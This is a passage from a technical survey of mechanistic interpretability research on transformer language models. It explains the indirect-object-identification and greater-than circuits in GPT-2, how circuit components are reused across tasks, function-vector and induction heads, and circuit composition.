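The inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must have copied information about its position to the second. Path patching into the inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. With help from previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Their output at the second "John" serves as a pointer to the first, whereas in the usual induction mechanism it would raise the score of "went" as the next word.

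To confirm that the pointer originates here, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by altering the inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore reach the inhibition heads some other way, presumably straight from the second "John".

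### The example sentence, stage by stage

The model computes the stages for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in the following order.

| Head class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | points to the first "John" |
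| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | points to the first "John" and marks a repeat |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the movers' attention away from "John" |
| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | adds little while the movers work |

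Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurrier attention patterns than the other heads in their classes. They act on the inhibition heads' keys, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads strengthen the position signal.

Wang and colleagues summarize this circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeat, the inhibition heads carry out the removal, and the movers produce the output. The algorithm simplifies the circuit, since the inhibition heads only make the movers attend less to "John" and don't delete it. It also leaves out the two heads that work against the right answer.

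### Negative and backup movers

The negative movers resemble the movers except that they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on a large sample of ordinary web text. They found that if earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

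When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. On the IOI task, the copied word is correct, so suppressing it makes the right answer less likely. The name "negative mover" describes this effect on one kind of sentence, but the head's main role in general is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also found that the head reduces the model's overconfidence, which fits the hedging idea, but they don't claim to know why training produces such heads.

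Wang and colleagues discovered the backup movers when they disabled all three movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight heads that had contributed little before now had a noticeable direct effect. Four of them behave much like ordinary movers, two attend to both names equally, and two attend more to "John". Wang and colleagues included every head that had an effect above 2% and was not in another class, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

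McDougall and colleagues later explained part of this compensation by analysing the weights. They found that when the movers copy a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Disabling the movers therefore makes the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less. In their test, the reduced suppression from the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

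### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it, and the heads inside it at positions where they have no role. This left 1.1% of all head-position pairs intact. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, F(C) is that of the circuit, and K is a set of heads to remove.

**Faithfulness** is here the gap between the two averages:

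|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the 87% score. The MLP layers were left running throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit describes how attention heads move information about the names, but it does not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

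**Completeness** needs a separate test, because a circuit with only one of two parallel mechanisms can be perfectly faithful. If a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. The test therefore removes the same heads from each and compares the results:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference should be small for every possible K, but there are far too many sets to check. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well. Then they searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and the difference rose to as much as 3.09, almost the size of the full logit difference. By this test, the circuit is missing something important. The damaging sets contained heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

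**Minimality** asks whether each head *v* in the circuit is needed:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

A head passes if removing it changes the result markedly for at least one set K. For instance, the circuit has a logit difference of 0.24 without any inhibition heads. Restoring only head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, while restoring only 7.3 raises it to 0.43. All 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the full logit difference, but some backup movers only just reached that. The test is lenient because the researcher can search for the K that makes a head's effect largest.

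Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative movers or backups. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. The full circuit did better when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, which is the main argument for including the extra heads. Both circuits did about equally badly when they removed sets found by search.

### A circuit that relies on MLP layers

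In the IOI task the answer is already in the sentence, so a model can find it and copy it. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a task in the same model where copying is not enough. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They measured performance as the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones:

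probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > 32) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ 32)

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences made from one template and 120 nouns. The corrupted prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", so a component that favours years after the start year also favours 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original sentence.

Path patching from the logits led first to MLP layers 8 to 11. An MLP layer cannot fetch information from another position, so the start year has to reach the end of the sentence through attention heads. Seven heads do this, among them 5.5 and 6.9, the two clearest induction heads of the IOI circuit. They attend to the "32" and raise the score of "32" itself, which is a wrong answer. The MLP layers turn the heads' output into a preference for later years. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the years above 32, layer 11 mainly raises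 the next 50 or so, and layer 8 works mostly through the other three.

Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. No single neuron computes "greater than", because each adds a fixed pattern of scores at varying strength, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The summed output of the ten most important neurons approximates the comparison. It is less clear how the layers produce this output. The vectors that the MLP layers receive represent the years in numerical order, but removing the directions that carry this order had little effect on the model's performance.

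When the rest of the model ran on corrupted input, the circuit reached a probability difference of 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Corrupting the circuit instead, with the rest of the model intact, lowered the difference to −36.6%. The second test is strong evidence that the circuit is necessary on these sentences, since no backup components compensated for its loss.

### Beyond the original templates

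Hand tracing can establish a mechanism with causal support. In both studies, the researchers changed particular signals, and the output changed as their accounts predicted. Some of the heads' labels also hold outside the task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction.

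These results don't show that the mechanism covers the task in general, since a patching result holds only for the prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction on ordinary web text in a two-layer attention-only model. Keeping only the routes in that account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on prediction error, and adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The two-head mechanism is real, but in varied text the same heads also use information that a clean "A B C A" test doesn't reveal.

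The greater-than circuit's name is a poor guide to when the model uses it. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the start year. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, and adding another MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%. When they reversed the wording to "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still favoured later years, using the same circuit. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given a valid answer, the model used other components and repeated YY.

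The templates for the IOI circuit leave a similar question open because the repeated name is always also the subject of the last clause, so "remove the repeated name" and "avoid the last subject" give the same answer. Wang and colleagues separated the two rules by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names repeat. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, which confirms that it relies on detecting repeats. Yet it still chose correctly about three times in four, even though the three-step algorithm would have no name left to output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with a negative mover that seems to act differently. However, the circuit's scores in GPT-2 small are still averages over 15 templates and two name orders, which could hide differences between them.

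## The same heads at work in a second task

The IOI circuit describes how a model completes one kind of sentence. If a model had a separate circuit for every kind of sentence, a catalogue of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the network itself. Researchers knew that simple components such as induction heads contribute to many tasks, but it was less clear whether a larger structure of several classes of heads working in sequence could serve more than one. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, a spotlight poster at ICLR in 2024. They found that most of the IOI heads are also used in a task about the colours of objects, and they used their knowledge of the IOI circuit to correct most of the model's errors on that task.

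### The Colored Objects task

Each prompt describes three coloured objects on a table and asks for the colour of one of them. For example, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask "What color is the pencil?" and end with "A:". The correct continuation is "Blue". Merullo and colleagues adapted the task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and simplified it so that every prompt has the same number of tokens. They generated 1,000 prompts from 17 household objects and 8 colours.

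Each prompt is one-shot, meaning it contains a solved question of the same form before the test question. The solved question indicates that the next word should be a colour, and the model always predicted one of the three colours in the test question. Every error is therefore a wrong choice among those three, and guessing would score about 33%.

Colored Objects prompts look nothing like IOI sentences about Mary and John, but in both tasks the answer is already in the text next to some wrong candidates, and a repeated word helps to pick it out. In an IOI sentence, the repeated name is the one to avoid, while in a Colored Objects prompt, the repeated object ("pencil") is the one whose colour is the answer.

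GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. GPT-2 Medium did well above chance, but it was still right only 49.6% of the time.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium

The researchers first had to find the IOI circuit again because they were using GPT-2 Medium, a separate network from GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Medium, for example, has no connection with the mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. On all 1,000 IOI sentences tested, the larger model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one.

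Merullo and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching stage by stage. They first patched paths to the logits and found mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. They then patched paths to the movers' queries and found three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. Patching paths to the inhibition heads' values led them to duplicate-token and induction heads. The classes of heads and their order matched those in GPT-2 small.

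The main difference was in the negative mover, head 19.1. The negative movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, but 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. This helps the model, and path patching ranked 19.1 as the most important single head for the logit difference. Its queries depend on mostly different heads from those that steer the ordinary movers, which may be why it can attend to a different name. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the larger model has enough capacity to keep the two signals separate.

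### How the model finds the colour

They traced the Colored Objects circuit in the same way, using corrupted prompts that ask about a different object on the same table. The two circuits compare as follows.

| Stage | IOI sentence | Colored Objects prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads, including 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 | Largely the same heads |
| Steer the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 turn them away from the repeated name | Content-gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 help them find the colour of the repeated object |
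| Copy the answer | Movers, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | Largely the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover 19.1 | 19.1 has little effect |

At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it. Their output marks where the object appeared before. At the final colon, the content-gatherer heads then attend mostly to "pencil" and "color" in the question and carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it affects the movers' queries. The movers attend to the three colour words and copy the one they attend to most. Mover 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 for 13%.

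The term "content gatherer" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name because their heads play a qualitatively similar role.

To check that role, they blocked the content gatherers' attention from the final colon to the object in the question. If these heads carry all the information about which object the question concerns, the model should choose among the three colours at random and be right about 33% of the time. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, which removed about nine-tenths of the intact model's 16-percentage-point advantage over guessing. Setting the content gatherers' output to zero had a similar effect.

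Blocking attention to the word "color" did not hurt performance. This doesn't rule out that the heads use the word, because the solved question also indicates that a colour should come next.

### Counting the shared heads

Merullo and colleagues report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, when they keep the most important 2% of heads. They describe the difference as three inhibition heads and one negative mover in the IOI circuit, replaced by three content gatherers in the other. The numbers fit only if 32 is the count of all heads found in either circuit:

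25 shared + 3 inhibition + 1 negative mover + 3 content gatherers = 32

The figure is therefore a Jaccard index of 0.78 for nodes. It also implies that the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the published Colored Objects circuit as 27 heads in three groups, close to the 28 implied here.

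The threshold is harder to reconcile with the total. Two per cent of the model's 384 heads is about 8. If Merullo and colleagues took that many at each of the three patching stages, each circuit would have at most 24 heads. Deciding which heads belong to a circuit takes judgement in any case, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

Counting edges would probably give a very different result, because the heads that differ are in the middle of the circuit. Suppose, to simplify, that each circuit has 10 heads that detect the repeat, 3 that steer the movers and 10 movers, and that every head connects to every head in the next stage. Suppose also that the two circuits share the first and last groups but have different steering heads.

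| | In each circuit | Shared | In either circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 23 | 20 | 26 | 0.77 |
| Edges | 70 | 10 | 130 | 0.08 |

The two circuits here share only the edges from the movers to the logits. The real circuits are more complicated, and other shared paths would raise the overlap in edges. Still, two circuits can have a 78% overlap in heads even if the connections between those heads are largely different.

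Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they knew the task from earlier work and had noticed that it calls for a strategy similar to that of IOI, so the overlap between the two circuits needs a baseline. For contrast, they traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the greater-than task and naming the capital of a country after a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which 4 also belong to the Colored Objects circuit and 3 to the IOI circuit. The capitals circuit has 16 components and shares 4 with each. If the IOI and Colored Objects circuits have 29 and 28 heads, these overlaps correspond to Jaccard indices between 0.07 and 0.10, far below the 0.78 between IOI and Colored Objects.

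Part of this contrast comes from the method. MLP layers make up 9 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit and 9 of the 16 in the capitals circuit. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain none because Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads when tracing them. The greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 9 attention heads with Colored Objects, and the capitals circuit shares 4 of its 7. The shared heads are mostly induction heads and mover heads, so some of the 78% overlap comes from general-purpose heads that also appear in tasks with little resemblance to IOI.

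They also traced each task's circuit only once, from one set of prompts, so 0.78 can't be compared with the overlap that two searches for the same task would produce. That baseline can be low. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two automatic search methods on newer models and found an average overlap of just 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, while one of the methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between its circuits for different tasks. These results are a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from overlap alone.

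### Repairing the circuit

An experiment on the heads that the two circuits do not share gives better evidence for reuse. If the inhibition heads and mover heads form a unit that works on any list of candidates, giving the inhibition heads the right signal should improve the model's answers about colours.

Merullo and colleagues first looked at what these heads normally do on Colored Objects. The three inhibition heads attend to plausible places, the colours in the test question and the answer to the solved one, but spread their attention over all of them without favouring the wrong colours. Their net effect is slightly harmful, since replacing their output with output from another prompt raised the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover, 19.1, attends mostly to the first token, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle.

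The repair replaces the attention patterns of these four heads:

1. For each prompt, the researcher identifies the two wrong colours in the test question. If the question is about the blue pencil, these are "black" and "yellow".
2. At the final colon, the researcher forces heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 to put half of their attention on each wrong colour.
3. The rest of the model runs as usual and produces an answer.

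| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The repair caused no new mistakes, so it corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers. Separately, the two partial repairs gain 28.5 and 31.9 points, so on at least 100 prompts either one alone corrects the answer.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher has to know the answer to point the heads at the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at "black" and "yellow" almost automatically makes "blue" more likely. This confirms that the head is a negative mover but gives little evidence of a circuit.

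The inhibition heads provide a stricter test, since in the IOI circuit they work mainly by changing where the movers attend. If the same unit operates here, the movers should attend less to the wrong colours and contribute more to the right answer. Merullo and colleagues checked this on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, to avoid just comparing wrong answers with right ones. The movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled.

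The change was also concentrated in the expected heads. Among all the model's heads except the four altered ones, those with the largest original effect on the logits tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69. One inhibition head, 12.3, also directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement, so most of the improvement must have come through later heads.

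*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) helps to interpret this result by distinguishing two ways a shared head can differ between tasks. The head may respond to different facts in each task, or its output may affect later components differently. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium differ in the first way. In IOI sentences they depend on a repeated name, while in Colored Objects prompts they attend to colours that have not been repeated in the test question. But once the researcher corrects their attention, they affect the movers in much the same way in both tasks. The link from inhibition heads to movers is therefore available in both, although the unmodified model uses it well only in IOI.

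Merullo and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why the model doesn't use the link by itself. The content gatherers, which collect the information about which object matters, are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the signal may not be complete when the inhibition heads run. Head 12.3, for instance, cannot use the output of head 12.15 because the two are in the same layer. This remains a conjecture, and it doesn't account for all the errors. One mover, 19.15, has such a strong bias toward the word "brown" that it often promotes it when it is the wrong answer, and the model's answers also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the objects.

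### Inhibition heads and movers as a reusable part

If the link between inhibition heads and movers is general-purpose, it should also help the model in a task where researchers don't have to activate it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined the link more closely in GPT-2 small, then looked for such a task.

The analysis began with the weights. Each head's output-value matrix can be written as a sum of 64 simple components, each of which can write to the residual stream in only one direction. In each inhibition head, one or two of these components were a far better match than the rest for what mover head 9.9 reads. In head 8.6, the best component matched five standard deviations better than the average one. Deleting the best-matching component from a single head usually reduced the mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head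 7.3 made little difference.

These components carry a signal about position. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a fixed vector along one such direction, the mover avoided the first name in the sentence, and when they reversed the vector, it avoided the second. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the particular names. This helps to explain how the same heads could work for colours as well as people, since a signal to avoid the first candidate doesn't depend on what the candidates are.

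The new task, called Laundry List, names several objects and then repeats all but one of them in a different order, so the model has to supply the missing one. The inhibition heads were active on this task without any intervention. They attended to the repeated objects and turned the mover away from them, much as they do with a repeated name. This is more direct evidence of reuse than the repair, though the researchers had designed the task to activate these heads.

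The link also has limited capacity. To steer the mover among more than two objects, the researchers had to combine three components from two inhibition heads. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover attend to different positions in the list, but the regions became small and fragmented at around 9 or 10 objects. Setting the three components to suit the right answer's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The researchers supplied the answer's position, as in the Colored Objects repair, so these gains show what the link can do with that help, not how the model normally uses it.

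The evidence for this reusable part comes from two small models and from three tasks that all require choosing among candidates in the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from the Colored Objects study and a later test of the IOI circuit that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume it will or won't occur in a new setting.

Within the GPT-2 family, the overlap between the heads used in the two tasks changes with model size. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits in each task. In GPT-2 Large, the IOI and Colored Objects lists had five heads in common, all of them movers. In GPT-2 XL, the lists had none in common, but four of the ten IOI heads still acted as movers in both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover in both. A larger model has more heads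 that can do the same job, so two tasks may rely on different heads of the same kind.

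## Reuse and combination across other tasks, model sizes and languages

The IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, but in GPT-2 XL the ten most influential heads for each task did not overlap. Whether the larger model still reuses anything depends on what counts as reuse. Two tasks can use the same head, with the same weights. They can use different heads that fill the same role, such as copying a word into the prediction. They can also share an algorithm, which is an arrangement of roles. For example, some heads detect a repeat, others steer attention away from it and others copy what remains. A Jaccard index for nodes counts only identical heads, so comparisons between models have to use roles or algorithms.

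### Numerals, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared how GPT-2 small continues series of numerals, number words and months. A typical prompt ends "Bob was born in March. Grant was born in April. Madison was born in", and the model should supply "May". The corrupted prompts keep the same sentences but replace the series with randomly chosen months or numbers.

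To find each circuit, they worked from the last layer to the first, ablating one head or MLP layer at a time and discarding it if the remaining components kept at least 80% of the full model's logit difference. They then swept from the first layer to the last, and repeated both sweeps until they could discard no more components. Four heads mattered in all three tasks. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed each head from the circuit.

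| Head in GPT-2 small | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 0.1 is also one of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a series. On a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, where head 9.1 attends to the latest member and raises the score of the next one. MLP layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding that next member. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90%, and for most prompts the right answer became the model's top prediction only after that layer.

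Llama-2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, uses different heads for two of these roles. Head 5.25 links members that are in order, and head 20.17 raises the score of the next member. Removing head 20.17 reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. The GPT-2 prompts used the same sentence frames for all three tasks, so some of the overlap in GPT-2 could come from heads that process those frames. The Llama-2 prompts were bare series, so sentence frames can't explain the overlap in Llama-2.

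Lan and colleagues also removed each task's whole set of heads from Llama-2 7B and tested the model on arithmetic. It failed on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when they removed random heads. Arithmetic evidently depends on something in these sets, but the circuits are large, with 80 to 100 components each, and the test doesn't show which heads arithmetic needs or whether they play the same role in it as in the original tasks.

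### The steps of a written argument

In all these tasks, the model produces only one word. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, instead studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures so that it could not rely on remembered facts. In one puzzle, they told the model "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus" and asked whether Max is bright. The model wrote that Max is a lempus, that he is therefore a tumpus, and that he is therefore bright.

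Dutta and colleagues divided such replies into ten subtasks. Five are decisions about what to write next, three copy a statement from the puzzle, and two infer that A is C because A is B and B is C. They found that the different kinds of subtask use significantly overlapping sets of heads, with mechanisms similar to induction heads working together. In the first half of the network, heads move information between the names of related creatures, so that a pattern involving one can be applied to the other. The heads that write the answer appear from the 16th layer on. Several write it in parallel, taking it from the worked examples, the question or the steps the model has already written.

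All ten subtasks occur within one prompt format, so heads that process the format would appear in every set. The overlap is good evidence against separate sets of heads for copying and inferring, but weaker evidence that a shared head does the same thing at each step.

### Stable roles with changing effects

Researchers can describe the role of some heads without naming a task. One example is the successor head, which Gould and colleagues described in 2023, independently of Lan and colleagues. Given a token from an ordered series, such as "Thursday", it raises the score of the next one, "Friday". Bayat Makou and colleagues cite successor heads as a part that recurs across model families. A successor head cannot continue a series alone, because other heads have to find the series and its latest member.

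On IOI sentences, copy-suppression heads such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the same operation favours the correct name in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at different sizes. Earlier layers in Pythia predict both names, and the copy-suppression heads mostly lower the score of the repeated one, which is the wrong answer.

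### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, but later researchers attribute more of it to a different group of heads.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues showed that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs over many prompts for one task. Adding the antonym vector while the model processes a prompt with no antonym examples can make it produce antonyms. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, some of these heads attend to the example answers as an induction head would, but show no induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

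To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then set one head's output to its average on intact prompts:

function-vector score = score of the right answer with the head's output replaced − score without the replacement

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

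This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, the models did worse on tasks demonstrated by ten examples. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, removing the rest hurt models above 1 billion parameters about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap in harm between the two groups grew with model size.

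The two papers also measure in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues compare prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The early claim about induction heads therefore holds up better for predicting long texts than for learning a task from examples, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

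Some function-vector heads may also have started as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction is a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism, but also consider that these heads might perform both operations, with the induction score falling as their attention patterns diversify.

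Function-vector heads also differ in their effect on the answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) tested candidate heads in three Pythia models on prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the hidden rule might be to answer A if the numbers add up to more than 7. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, support the right letter, and others, called cancellers, suppress it. For one family of rules in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers lowered the right letter's advantage by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so ablating the whole group would hide both effects.

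The same six cancellers support the right answer on antonyms, since removing them lowered its logit by 1.56. Removing them raised it slightly on naming a country's capital, so knowing that two tasks share a head is not enough to predict whether it helps. The benefit of removing cancellers is less certain. Setting their outputs to zero improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings, but replacing them with average outputs gave no gain in one setting. The intact models were also right only 55–61% of the time on these two-choice tasks.

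### Induction of a function in Gemma-2 9B

The induction mechanism can recur as an algorithm even when the heads and the copied content differ. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 9B, a model from Google with 9 billion parameters. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. Using path patching, they arrived at the following account:

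1. At the "=" of each example, early layers draft the ordinary sum, such as 2 for "1+1".
2. At the answer "3", heads that attend to the previous token register that the answer differs from the draft.
3. At the final "=", six function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve that difference and add a shift of +1 to the residual stream.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce the answer.

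Steps 2 and 3 have the structure of the induction circuit, but they retrieve an operation rather than a token. With 16 examples, the model was right 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

Each head supplies only part of the shift. For a number *x*, head 39.7 promotes *x* + 1, and head 32.1 promotes all larger digits. Two weaker heads outside the six, 24.9 and 28.6, suppress *x* and *x* − 1. Adding the outputs of nine such heads while the model ran on the prompt "2=2, 3=" shifted its preference from 3 towards 4.

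Ye and colleagues then tested the six heads on adding two to a sum, giving the next letter after the correct multiple-choice answer, shifting letters in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs sharply reduced accuracy on all four tasks. The model retained some ability on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must contribute to those.

Base-8 addition shows that a model can reuse a mechanism for a task it doesn't fit. When the units add up to 8 or more, the base-10 sum needs correcting. For example, 13 + 35 is 48 in base 10 but 50 in base 8. The model got 16 of 100 sums right when both digits needed correcting, and 14 of 100 when only the units digit did. Without the six heads, it left every sum uncorrected, which suggests that the heads make the corrections, though they usually fail to when one is needed.

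Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the final group was less clear in Mistral. In Llama-2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31 and do not overlap with the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found before layer 20. These results are evidence that the same arrangement of roles recurs in models much larger than GPT-2, but they cover only tasks whose second step is a shift. The circuit is also not fully faithful or complete.

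### Joining circuits for string editing

If circuits are modular, researchers should be able to combine them as well as find parts they share. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this with ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on these operations and their compositions. Unlike the other models discussed here, it has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output.

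Their nodes are single numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP modules, much smaller than heads. A circuit is a mask with a switch *m* for each number:

value used = m · z + (1 − m) · average of z

Here *z* is the number's value in the current run. The search looks for the mask that minimises

mismatch with the full model's output + λ · (sum of all m)

so that λ sets the price of a larger circuit. Since gradient descent cannot train an on–off switch directly, Mondorf and colleagues wrote *m* as 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), trained *s*, and gradually raised β until each switch was practically 0 or 1. On small transformers compiled from known programs, the method recovered every neuron in the circuit.

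Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. All the circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 on their own operation, and several also did well on copying. But a high score on another operation can be misleading. Copying turns "A B C" into "A B C", while the echo operation turns it into "A B C C", so a circuit that can only copy gets most of echo's output right. They therefore also scored circuits only at the positions where the two operations' correct outputs differ.

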